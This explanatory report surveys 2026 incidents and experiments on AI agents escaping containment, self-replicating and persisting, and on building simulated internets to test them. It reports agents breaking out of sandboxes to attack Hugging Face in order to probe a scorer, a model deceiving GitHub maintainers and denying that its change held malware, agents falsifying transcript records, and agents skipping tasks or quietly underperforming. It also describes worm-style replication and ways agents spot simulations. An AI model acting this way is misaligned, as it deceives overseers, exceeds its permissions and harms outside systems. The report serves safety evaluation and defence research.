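In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's first account, the agents were supposed to work alone in an environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for installing software. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

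Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

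Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks, but wrongly believed the automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

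OpenAI was slow to connect the attack with its own tests. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have prompted a faster response. The behaviour behind the attack had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the company's findings.

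Afterwards, OpenAI reported the previously unknown flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out plans for stronger network protections, regular automated security testing, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. Doing more than fixing the one flaw is sensible because capable agents may find others.

METR's researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their review did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. Anyone running a persistence test should therefore keep the records on a system that the agents cannot reach.

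### Accounts, deception and being challenged

Opening accounts took Mythos 5 much longer than choosing its attack. Anthropic's timeline of the PyPI run covers 1,881 actions. The model reached the internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69. It then tried one email provider after another until about action 300, and spent much of the next 260 actions looking for a phone number, which it needed for an email account. It didn't publish the package until around action 1,400.

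The model also tried to get money for a phone number, including by looking for cryptocurrency and trying credentials for online payment services, but these attempts failed. It eventually got past the sign-up checks with a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. This is only one run, but it suggests that ordinary sign-up checks can delay an agent for a long time without stopping it. A mock service that grants an account on the first request would leave out most of this difficulty.

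The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether agents could pass stricter checks. An email address or a PyPI account does not require the identity check that a bank makes, so Mythos 5's success is weak evidence that it could open a bank account. Agents also sometimes didn't need an account. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got outside computing power without having to earn anything, because a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left computing space there open to anyone on the internet, and the agents ran commands on it.

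An agent could do a lot once it had an account. Chaos Labs reports that in one AISI run, Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories and 33 software releases on GitHub. Activity on this scale may be useful to an agent, but it also gives the provider more chances to notice the agent.

The clearest deception was using false identities against the GitHub maintainers. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI considered the deception a by-product of pursuing a difficult task, and noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. The difference may arise because the GitHub plan needed a person's approval, whereas the PyPI package could do damage before anyone reviewed it.

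When a GitHub user warned that Mythos 5's proposed change contained malware, the model denied it. It then swapped in a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed a mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found that it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A rogue agent might use similar tactics to keep an account after a provider becomes suspicious.

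In the PyPI case, PyPI's automated systems removed the package within about an hour. The model later worked on another malicious package, which resembles an attempt to recover from the takedown. The session timed out while the model was still preparing it, so it is unknown whether the attempt would have succeeded.

Some agents stopped without being told to. Anthropic's internal research model ended its attack once it concluded that its target was real, and Google reported that Gemini did the same. But when Anthropic replayed parts of its model's run, the model continued the attack in most of the replays. It may have stopped the first time by luck, and a single run in which an agent stops is weak evidence that it would stop again.

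Anthropic also tested whether a reminder would stop Mythos 5. It replayed the PyPI run from points near harmful actions and inserted a message telling the model to leave alone any system its task did not name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The result supports the Australian Signals Directorate's warning against relying only on prompts, especially for a test that lasts a month.

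### What the incidents leave unmeasured

None of these agents had to keep itself running, because the testers supplied the computing power and hosted the models. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out of the test. The longest of Anthropic's runs involved about 34 hours of work.

The message board that OpenAI's agents used shows how a project can outlast one of its members. As its computing budget ran down, the agent that created the board handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But OpenAI had started and paid for the successor, so the first agent never had to obtain a replacement itself, which is harder than passing on its work.

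Researchers also can't tell from the end of the Hugging Face attack how well the agents would have coped with the company's defences if they had kept their computing power. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day.

The agents' goals differed from a rogue agent's too. Like the models that Air and colleagues tested, they had been instructed to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence that agents would attack without being told to. They also had little reason to stay unnoticed for months. An agent trying to persist might avoid scanning 9,000 targets or arguing in public with a GitHub user, so defenders could find it harder to detect than these agents.

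The known incidents are also not a representative sample. Testers found several of them only by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure, and developers chose how much to publish. Any intrusions that neither the victim nor the tester noticed would be missing, and those would be the most useful cases for learning how agents hide.

AISI's one-hour containment is weak evidence that a rogue agent could be stopped easily, because AISI controlled the machines the agents ran on and could shut them all down without first finding the agents' outside accounts. If an agent were running on servers rented under several false names, a defender would have to find each server and persuade its provider to act, and the agent could move in the meantime.

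## Cheaper tests of single steps and of replication in closed networks

In the 2026 incidents, testers supplied the computing power, so no agent had to rent a server or install a copy of itself to keep running. Researchers have measured those skills in separate experiments, which are cheaper than imitating the whole internet and much safer than using the real one. Some experiments test a single step, such as opening an account. Others put an agent in a closed network to see whether it can copy itself from machine to machine.

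A tester first has to decide which steps matter. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder said her team writes a story of how something very bad might happen, works out what the model would have to do in it, and turns those activities into experiments. She said working out what the model would have to do isn't always straightforward. If the team gets this wrong, a model could fail every experiment and still be able to do the harm in another way.

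### From twelve tasks to a fault tree

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built and tested four agents, three based on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each attempted the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open model on a rented server, and writing a script to restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than surviving in the outside world, so an agent that could survive there should pass most or all of them.

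The agents often made plausible plans and then got stuck on complications. In the phishing task, one agent delegated the background research without naming the target's university, and the research covered a different person with the same name. The agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so for most tasks the researchers gave them working account details. This let the researchers observe later steps, but it removed an obstacle that would probably have stopped these agents early on. By 2026 that obstacle was weaker, since Mythos 5 eventually got an email account.

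The team cautioned that each failure applied only to the particular agent they had built, and that somebody else could make a better agent from the same model by training it further or giving it better tools. They also warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chose the tasks for RepliBench more systematically. It adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an unwanted event, such as an engine failure, back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. RepliBench's tree starts with a successful replication and breaks it down into the four abilities mentioned earlier (obtaining weights, copying onto new computers, obtaining resources and persisting). AISI divided each of these until the pieces were small enough to test, which produced 20 families of tasks. AISI gives the number of individual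 tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another, without explaining the difference.

Where possible, RepliBench uses mock services in place of real companies. In one family of tasks, the agent signs up for an imitation of Amazon's cloud service and has to complete simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to pass a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check with an invented identity. RepliBench also simulates payment processors and people whom the agent can try to persuade to give it money. No real bank or cloud provider has to consent, and a tester can give every model the same checks, which is hard to do with a real provider that keeps changing them.

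The institute tested seven of the most capable models of early 2025. When allowed ten attempts, the best model had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models did well on tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as choosing a suitable server on a provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading the simulated people. All of them failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to extract weights from behind realistic protections or to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

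The zero score on the identity check will probably go out of date sooner than the other findings. The models mostly produced crude identity documents, and the institute expected later models to do much better because image generation had improved since the test. Even a pass would be limited evidence that a model could satisfy a real bank, though. RepliBench uses a simple image-based check, whereas a US bank must also collect an identification number and verify enough of the customer's details to form a reasonable belief about who they are.

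RepliBench's persistence tasks need similar care. In the institute's example, an agent follows a fixed specification to build a system that controls a network of machines. An agent could pass that task without anyone trying to remove it. The score measures whether the agent can build something that would help it survive, which is useful but is a proxy for survival.

### What a pass or a failure implies

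The institute treats failing any of these tasks as a sign that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat passing all of them as proof that it can. An agent may fail to combine the steps, since money has to arrive before the bill is due and an early mistake can ruin a later step. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten without a failure is about 35%. A capable agent may notice a failure and go back, which would improve its chances. Steps can also interfere with each other, for instance if the way an agent earns money gets it banned by the company that hosts it.

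Inferring inability from failure is more useful for safety, because a developer could cite a failed test as a reason to think a model isn't dangerous yet. But the inference works only if the failed step is necessary. A fault tree normally has "and" junctions, where everything below has to happen, and "or" junctions, where any one of several things is enough. Getting computing power is an "or" junction. An agent that can't pass an identity check may be unable to open a bank account, but it could pay a less demanding seller in cryptocurrency, or use a machine that someone has left open, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. If one route has no chance of success and another has a 30% chance, the agent still has a 30% chance of getting computing power.

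The tree may also omit a route. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses agents that spread without controlling a model themselves. Each copy would query a leading commercial model, so the agent would not need to steal or move weights, and failing RepliBench's weight-extraction tasks wouldn't stop it. However, it would depend on an account that the model's developer could close. The post predicts that the distinction will fade as open models improve and such agents begin to run their own models.

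Failures can also mislead because the model may not have tried. Besides the models that noticed the simulation and refused, the institute saw some skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious and others end their runs early despite instructions not to. All of these behaviors lower the score without being evidence of inability. This is dangerous in a test meant to rule out an ability, because a model that has the ability can still fail. Testers can partly correct for this by counting refusals separately and by repeating the test on a version of the model trained not to refuse, but neither method will detect a model that quietly does poor work.

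### Ten tries in a laboratory

RepliBench's headline figure is based on whether an agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which exceeds 50% once p is above about 6.7%. An agent could therefore reach the institute's 50% mark on a task that it fails about 14 times out of 15.

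| Chance of success per attempt | Within three attempts | Within ten attempts | Average failures before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 19% | 50% | 14 |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 4 |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 1 |

In a laboratory, the 14 failures use only a little computing time. Outside, the agent could lose an account, a phone number or a deposit with each failure. The attempts would also no longer be independent, because a provider that has just rejected one suspicious application may examine the next more closely. An agent with enough money for three attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding, even though it had reached the 50% mark in the test.

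The 6.7% is a minimum, however, and the same score could come from a far more reliable agent. The best model might have solved half of the tasks in a family every time and the rest never. That would also give a 50% success rate over ten attempts, but the agent would rarely waste an account on the tasks it could do. To tell these cases apart, testers need to publish single-attempt success rates for each task.

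*METR Updates & Research Directions* describes a similar problem with tests of AI research skills. Splitting an eight-hour budget into separate 30-minute attempts and keeping only the best result improved performance a lot, and it helped a newer Claude model more than an older one. Barnes wondered how fairly such results represent real-world performance. For persistence, that depends on the step. An agent looking for an email provider can try another if one fails, as Mythos 5 did for hundreds of actions, so a ten-attempt score is a reasonable measure. It's a poor measure of any step where a failure alerts somebody. A mock service could represent this by closing the agent's account or raising the price after a failed attempt.

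### Copying across closed networks

Contained replication trials test several steps at once. The agent has to put a working copy of itself somewhere new, and the tester can check whether the copy runs. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that agents built on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba had done this in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. In March 2025, they reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could do it. The models' weights were already on machines the agents could use, so the agents didn't have to break into anything.

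*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the earlier Fudan study, accepts that the agent copied its weights and supporting software and adjusted its approach after errors. It points out that this falls short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which also requires earning money and getting more computing power. The critique still considers the result important because, if even fairly weak models can copy themselves, researchers can compare models of different strengths under tight controls to learn how replication works.

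In the trial by Air and colleagues mentioned earlier, Palisade Research, a US organisation, also required the agent to break into the target server. Each server had one of four kinds of planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, and start a server running a model, along with a copy of the agent's own supporting software and instructions. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a large open-weight model, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the flaw. The newer, smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% while running on a single graphics processor.

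Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 81%. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released less than a year earlier, in May 2025, scored about 5% on the same test, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (other summaries give 6%).

The researchers had the Claude and GPT agents, including Opus 4.6, install Qwen's weights instead of their own, because those models run on their developers' servers and the agents can't access their weights. The copy would therefore be weaker than the original. If Opus 4.6 succeeds 81% of the time and each later copy succeeds 33% of the time, the best rate for a Qwen model, the chance of a chain of three copies with one attempt each is about 9%. If every copy were as capable as Opus 4.6, it would be about 53%. The 81% is good evidence about what the most capable models can do with a vulnerable server, but much weaker evidence about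 how far such a chain would spread, unless someone had stolen or leaked those models' weights.

Critics mostly objected to the targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought the test environments were much easier to break into than many real ones. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the models were so large that moving one could produce suspicious traffic on a monitored network. At two bytes per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model's weights), Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes. These experts were also more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about an AI going rogue on its own.

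The planted flaws make the success rates a poor guide to how often an agent would get into an ordinary company's server. They don't explain the rise from about 5% to 81%, because both models faced the same kind of target. The incidents of 2026 partly answer the objection about the break-in, since agents entered several real companies whose security nobody had weakened for a test. They don't answer the objection about moving and running a large model unnoticed. Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from its results to the outside world, but it assumes that agents would hack and spread as effectively there, which the critics dispute.

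### A worm that steals its computing power

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop one by fixing the flaws it uses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to plan a different attack for each machine. When it takes over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installs a copy of the model there. Other infected machines send their queries to the ones running the model.

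The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had given every machine a common, real-world weakness. They repeated the experiment 15 times and let the worm run for seven days each time without human help, which is about 60 times as long as Palisade's chain of three copies. On average, the worm:

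- identified 31.3 weaknesses
- gained elevated access to 23.1 machines
- copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network

In its longest chain, the worm reached seven generations of copies, and the average run reached about five. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. But 23.1 is 70% of 33, and the higher figure seems to be the share of the identified weaknesses.)

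Since every machine was vulnerable, the 62% is the rate of spread among vulnerable machines. If only one machine in ten on a company's network had such a weakness, the same rate would mean about 6% of the network. The worm might infect even fewer, because an infected machine may not be connected to another vulnerable one. But the worm isn't limited to weaknesses known when its model was trained. It exploited three that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended, by reading the published warnings about them. A company that takes months to install patches would leave such a worm plenty of time to exploit new weaknesses.

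Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reviewed the worm's success rate at each stage. The worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and copied itself in 88% of the remaining cases, which gives about 37% for a complete attack. He noted that the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying stage. The worm reached more than 37% of the machines, presumably because it had a week to try again. Retrying took the worm almost no effort, but it would take considerable effort for an agent that needs a fresh account each time.

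The worm is important evidence on persistence because it uses other people's machines for computing power. The imagined agent described earlier had to earn a dollar an hour for each processor, but the worm has no bill to pay and no provider account that someone could close. The researchers argue that removing any single point would not halt its spread. It also runs on an open-weight model small enough for one processor, so no AI company can cut it off. Bills and identity checks are therefore less of a barrier than they seem in tests that assume an agent must rent its servers.

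But machines without a graphics processor depend on the ones that have one, so a defender who first cleaned the machines with graphics processors might leave much of the worm unable to plan. The published figures count the machines the worm reached, but they don't measure how many it would keep once administrators began to remove it.

Guan and colleagues also made their worm easier to catch than a criminal's might be. They gave it no instructions or tools for covering its tracks, and added improvements that would help it hide only if they needed them to show that the threat was credible. This was responsible, but it means the trial provides little evidence about how well such a worm could hide. To contain the worm, they enforced the network's limits in the software that ran the virtual machines, outside the machines it was meant to attack. They plan to publish the test environment but to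 give the worm itself only to researchers vetted by their university. Other teams could then test defences on the same network without building it themselves.

### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments involving much cheaper hardware. They tested whether small models could find poorly secured devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes, copy themselves there and keep spreading. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence.

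Anthropic also ran a simplified version without some of the security steps. In that version, the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed it, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

The gap between these results matters because a replicator needs both skill and somewhere to run. The small models fit on cheap devices. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reported that one with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried. But the small models weren't skilled enough to finish the task. Anthropic showed that a larger model can run on cheap hardware if several devices share the work, and it got a relatively large one to run, slowly,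 on 15 TV boxes.

A shared model could be fragile, because people unplug their televisions. If each of 15 boxes has a 99% chance of staying on for a day and the model needs all of them, it has about an 86% chance of lasting the day and about a 35% chance of lasting a week. Spare boxes would improve those odds but require breaking into more homes. Insecure devices are plentiful. According to Cybernews, Kimwolf, an existing network of hijacked devices, included more than 1.8 million running Android.

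Anthropic estimated that, if small models kept improving at their past rate, one that fits on low-cost devices could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, less than three months after it published the study. The estimate is an extrapolation. So far, only a larger model had completed the full sequence, and only in a test with some of the security removed. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices. It expected that such a population would grow slowly, perhaps taking days to double, and would be hard to shut down because it has no central switch. Slow growth would give defenders some time, but the claim about shutdown needs a test in which someone actually tries to shut the population down.

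### Bills, identity checks and removal

In the published results of these four projects, no agent had to earn its running costs or pass an identity check. In the worm and household-device projects, this was because the researchers were studying agents that steal computing power and so don't need an account. Those results provide little evidence about agents that rent their servers. Anthropic's researchers expected that kind too, and mentioned a model that "scams people for compute credits" as one form that replication might take. To measure such an agent's chances, a replication trial would have to include a cloud provider and potential victims.

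The lack of opposition is a bigger limitation, because it affects both agents that rent and agents that steal. According to Euronews (2026), researchers argue that switching off a single infected machine wouldn't stop an agent whose copies were already running on others. The same is true of any worm, yet defenders have contained many. Containment depends on whether defenders can find copies faster than the agent makes them. Palisade's trial didn't test this, and the other trials' main results are about whether agents can copy themselves and how far the copies spread.

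Contained trials have moved quickly from copying files on a familiar machine to a week of unassisted spread across a varied network. They make it hard to argue that the difficulty of copying will stop a rogue agent, at least where vulnerable machines are available. They provide much less evidence about whether the copies would last.

### Judging replication from general ability

A tester could also skip replication tasks and measure a model's general capabilities instead. METR has moved in this direction by setting aside its separate threshold for autonomous replication. In November 2025, it judged the risk of rogue replication from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max largely by the model's time horizon.

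A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and AI research, and fitted a curve of its success rate against task length. The 50% horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 30 minutes.

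METR then made a deliberately aggressive projection of what OpenAI might reach by April 2026, and got 13 hours and 25 minutes. It thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for rogue replication. Its main reason was that an agent would have to carry out more complex operations much more reliably, because it would face opponents such as fraud teams and the police. METR had also found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. If benchmarks overstate the agents' abilities and the scores are still too low, a separate replication test would add little.

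This approach lets testers use the same tasks to help judge several dangers, and the results form a trend that they can project forward. This matters because a developer deciding whether to continue training needs to know what the next model could do, and a replication test records only what the current one can do.

However, the argument holds only if general ability limits what an agent can do in a narrow field, and the worm is evidence against relying on this. Its model was small enough to run on a single processor, and its creators acknowledge that such models lose track of long tasks, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. They compensated with software that divided the work into stages and supplied the relevant technical information at each one. A tester who looked only at the model's general ability could easily have underestimated the worm. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with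 two alternative sets of supporting software and found that they probably lowered its score, but neither was built for spreading across networks.

The 20-hour level is also a judgement. METR compared the projected horizon with the ability it expected replication to require, but it had no experiment showing that agents begin to survive takedowns at 20 hours, or at 40. Its tasks also might not have been able to measure a horizon near 20 hours. A hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task had a horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours after METR removed some problematic tasks.

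The assessment also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and knew of no evidence contradicting the results. METR did not verify these assurances independently, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. An outside reader therefore can't check everything the conclusion depends on, though this doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

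METR's conclusion covered only six months, and METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. That period ended in spring 2026, so the assessment offers no reassurance about models released since. Some agents in the 2026 incidents worked for as long as 34 hours, but that doesn't show they could reliably complete a task that takes a person that long.

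A low time horizon can be a good reason to think that a model won't persist, but a high one is a much weaker reason to think that it will. A model that programs excellently could still lose its money to a bad customer or its only server to a fraud team. As general scores rise, they become less useful for ruling out persistence, and testers have a greater need for environments that include customers and fraud teams.

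## How copies of the internet are built, and what they cost

Researchers and companies have already built most of the parts of a simulated internet, but mainly to train and test agents for shopping and office work. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* reports that large technology companies are putting resources into copies of websites because older training methods don't prepare agents for the complexity of the real ones. A persistence test could reuse much of this work, but would have to add the obstacles that could stop a rogue agent, such as fraud checks, bills and account closures.

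### The layers of a simulated internet

The agent must run on a machine with no route to the public internet. Testers often use a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The hackathon project *agent testnet a parallel internet for ai agents* gives each virtual machine a single network connection, a tunnel to a system the testers control. That system drops all traffic to anything outside the test.

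Testers also run a private version of the Domain Name System, which translates a name such as github.com into the numerical address of a server. The private version gives the address of a copy instead of the real site. Irregular's tests lacked this protection. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a variation in which a proxy server intercepts the agent's requests and answers them with a copied site.

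A copied site provides the pages, buttons and forms that the agent sees, and a mock service behind it keeps the records. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants on a simulated desktop computer with 17 web applications. Its mock bank, Gringotts, supports transfers, bill payments and statements. If the agent orders food from HangryDash, a copy of the delivery site DoorDash, a charge appears at the bank and a confirmation appears in the agent's email. A persistence test would need links like these so that, for example, a frozen bank account leads to an unpaid server bill.

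Some services also need simulated people. In an experiment on the safety of personal assistants, *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) used a language model to play the agent's user. The model received a description of the user and the task, and could answer the agent's questions and grant or refuse permission. In a persistence test, similar models could play customers and support staff.

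Finally, testers need a record of each run and a way to start again. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents on mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. It saved each service's database before a task and compared it with the database afterwards. An agent that claimed to have sent an email would get credit only if the database contained the email. This check would catch the false claims of success that the AI Security Institute saw in RepliBench.

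Li and colleagues also stored their task files where the agent had no permission to read them, but still saw agents try to get around the sandbox's limits.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the agent owes a mock cloud provider $24 for a day's use of a graphics processor. A test that combined these designs might handle the payment as follows:

1. The agent's browser requests the bank's web address, and the sandbox sends the request to the proxy.
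2. The proxy presents a certificate, the digital proof that browsers use to check that a site is genuine. The browser accepts it because the testers have set the browser to trust certificates that they issue.
3. The agent logs in and fills in the payment form, which the proxy passes to the mock bank.
4. The bank checks the balance and applies its fraud rules. If it approves the payment, it moves $24 to the provider's account in its database.
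5. The bank notifies the provider, which marks the bill as paid and sends a receipt through the mock email service.
6. The bank's reply returns through the proxy, and the agent sees its new balance.
7. A recorder outside the agent's machine saves the request, the reply and the changes to each database.

If the bank instead freezes the account at step 4, the agent sees an error message and the bill stays unpaid, so the provider later shuts down the server. The tester can then see whether the agent had kept money elsewhere or can persuade the bank to reopen the account.

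The services need to stay consistent with one another. Li and colleagues kept their five services separate, with no shared records, and combined them for tasks that needed several. Keeping them separate makes each service easier to test and reuse, but for a persistence test, someone would have to write and test the connections between the bank, the provider and the email service.

### Google's Mirror Dimension

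Google built Mirror Dimension to test auto browse, a Chrome mode in which an AI agent uses websites on a person's behalf. Engineers needed agents to take thousands of actions across hundreds of sites. The public web was unsuitable because sites keep changing and an agent could do harm there. The engineers also wanted every run to start from the same state, which is impossible on a live site.

When the agent visits a real address, such as www.youtube.com, Google's proxy returns a generated site. Google chose this over putting all the copies under one obviously artificial address because it found that agents sent to such an address easily suspected a test. Unfinished or static pages could also make them suspicious.

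Using real addresses makes the test more convincing and lets the agent use what it already knows about well-known sites, but a leak would send the agent to a real business. Jang and colleagues avoided this risk by renaming every product they copied, but many of their names come from films and television. An agent that recognises Gringotts as the wizards' bank from *Harry Potter* is unlikely to believe that the bank's money is real. A persistence tester could choose more ordinary names and register the addresses first, though the agent would still have to learn unfamiliar services.

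Certificates may also be a weakness in a persistence test. Google's agents work through a browser, so they have little opportunity to check who issued a site's certificate. A rogue agent would normally be able to run commands, so it could inspect the certificates of the sites it visited and discover that the same unfamiliar authority had issued them all.

A person describes what users of a site should be able to do, and AI agents build it. A research agent writes the specification, which for a shop might include a basket that keeps its contents and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then click through the site, look at screenshots and report problems until the builder has fixed them. In Google's demonstration, one fix creates a new problem, which the critics catch on their next pass.

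Google's isolated internet is mainly for testing defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make an agent do something its user never asked for. Google can plant these instructions in text, images or the labels that screen readers use. Its engineers first selected the attack by adding a code to the page's address, but models often noticed it, according to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026). The engineers then moved the code to a part of the request that doesn't appear in the address.

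Mediasat reports that one engineer can now generate more than 1,000 variants of an attack in a day, over 30 times as many as by hand. This figure does not measure how many attacks succeed or whether agents behave the same way on the real web. The size of the environment is a little unclear, because Google refers to thousands of simulated websites in its introduction and later to populating and maintaining hundreds of interactive pages.

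Mirror Dimension tests whether an outsider can turn an honest agent against its user, so it includes attackers. A persistence test would need defenders instead, but it could use the same isolation, proxy and site-building system. Google's engineers have suggested extending the design to coding agents, which would bring it closer to a persistence test.

### Checking a mock service against the original

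A mock service can look right but respond incorrectly. To check for this, Li and colleagues sent requests to real accounts and recorded the replies, then sent the same requests to their mock services. They checked that the replies contained the same fields and types of data, and that each request changed the records in the same way.

The checks revealed 11 recurring kinds of bug, which the researchers fixed. The researchers also documented 65 quirks of the real services, an average of 13 per service. An agent that has learned from documentation and code for the real Gmail may rely on these quirks. If the copy lacks them, the agent can fail at a task it would have completed on the real service, or complete one it would have failed.

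The five services together accept 198 kinds of request, which the researchers checked with 169 recorded examples and 328 automated tests. At least 29 kinds of request therefore had no recording of their own. Nine of these were shortcuts that the researchers added to the copy of Google Docs for the agents' convenience, and the real Google Docs has no exact equivalent. Such shortcuts are a concern in persistence tests because an agent on the real internet would have to manage without them.

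This method works well for ordinary requests, which a researcher can safely make from their own account, but much less well for the responses that matter most to persistence. To record how a bank reacts to suspected fraud, a tester would have to provoke a response from its fraud team, which raises the legal problems discussed earlier. Even with the bank's permission, one recorded account closure would reveal little about the rules that led to it.

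Even when simulated services respond accurately, a test can be unfair if agents can't look up documentation as they could on the real internet. When Li and colleagues gave agents no instructions for the services' commands, the agents made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. A simulated internet needs to include manuals and help pages, or the tester may mistake missing instructions for a lack of ability.

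### Websites cloned by coding agents

Checking five services this carefully is practical, but an agent trying to earn money might visit dozens of sites. Jang and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build all 17 of their applications. The applications share a fictional user, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*, whose records include 1,812 bank transactions and 2,398 emails. His trip to Philadelphia appears in his bank account, calendar, messages and browsing history.

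Connected records make the tasks harder. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models tested, fully solved 55.4% of all tasks but only 36% of those involving seven or more applications. This fits the AI Security Institute's warning that an agent can pass tests of single steps and still fail to combine them.

*WebHarbor* (2026), released in November, is a much larger collection, with 153 copied websites. Copying all of a site such as Amazon would be impractical, so the WebHarbor team started with a list of tasks and built only the pages, data and functions those tasks required. Coding agents explored each real site, wrote the copy and tried to complete the tasks in it. Whenever a page or function was missing, they added it and tried again.

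The coding agents missed many mistakes that human reviewers spotted easily. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. Google's system is different, but it seems to rely mostly on AI critics, and these results are a reason to be cautious about relying on them alone.

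When testers know the task, they can sensibly limit the work by building only what it requires. This approach suits persistence tests less well because testers cannot predict how an agent will try to earn money or where it will look for a new server. An agent that leaves the expected path may find that nearly every other address is dead. It could then correctly conclude that it is in a simulation, or fail because its plan required a site that the testers never built.

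### Replies invented by a language model

Another option is to let a language model make up the reply to each request. Nöther and colleagues did this to test agents with 473 add-on skills, which connected to many different services and sometimes to physical devices such as speakers. They rejected running the real tools in isolated containers because these would have been hard to set up at this scale, and many of the tools would still have had to contact live services and people outside.

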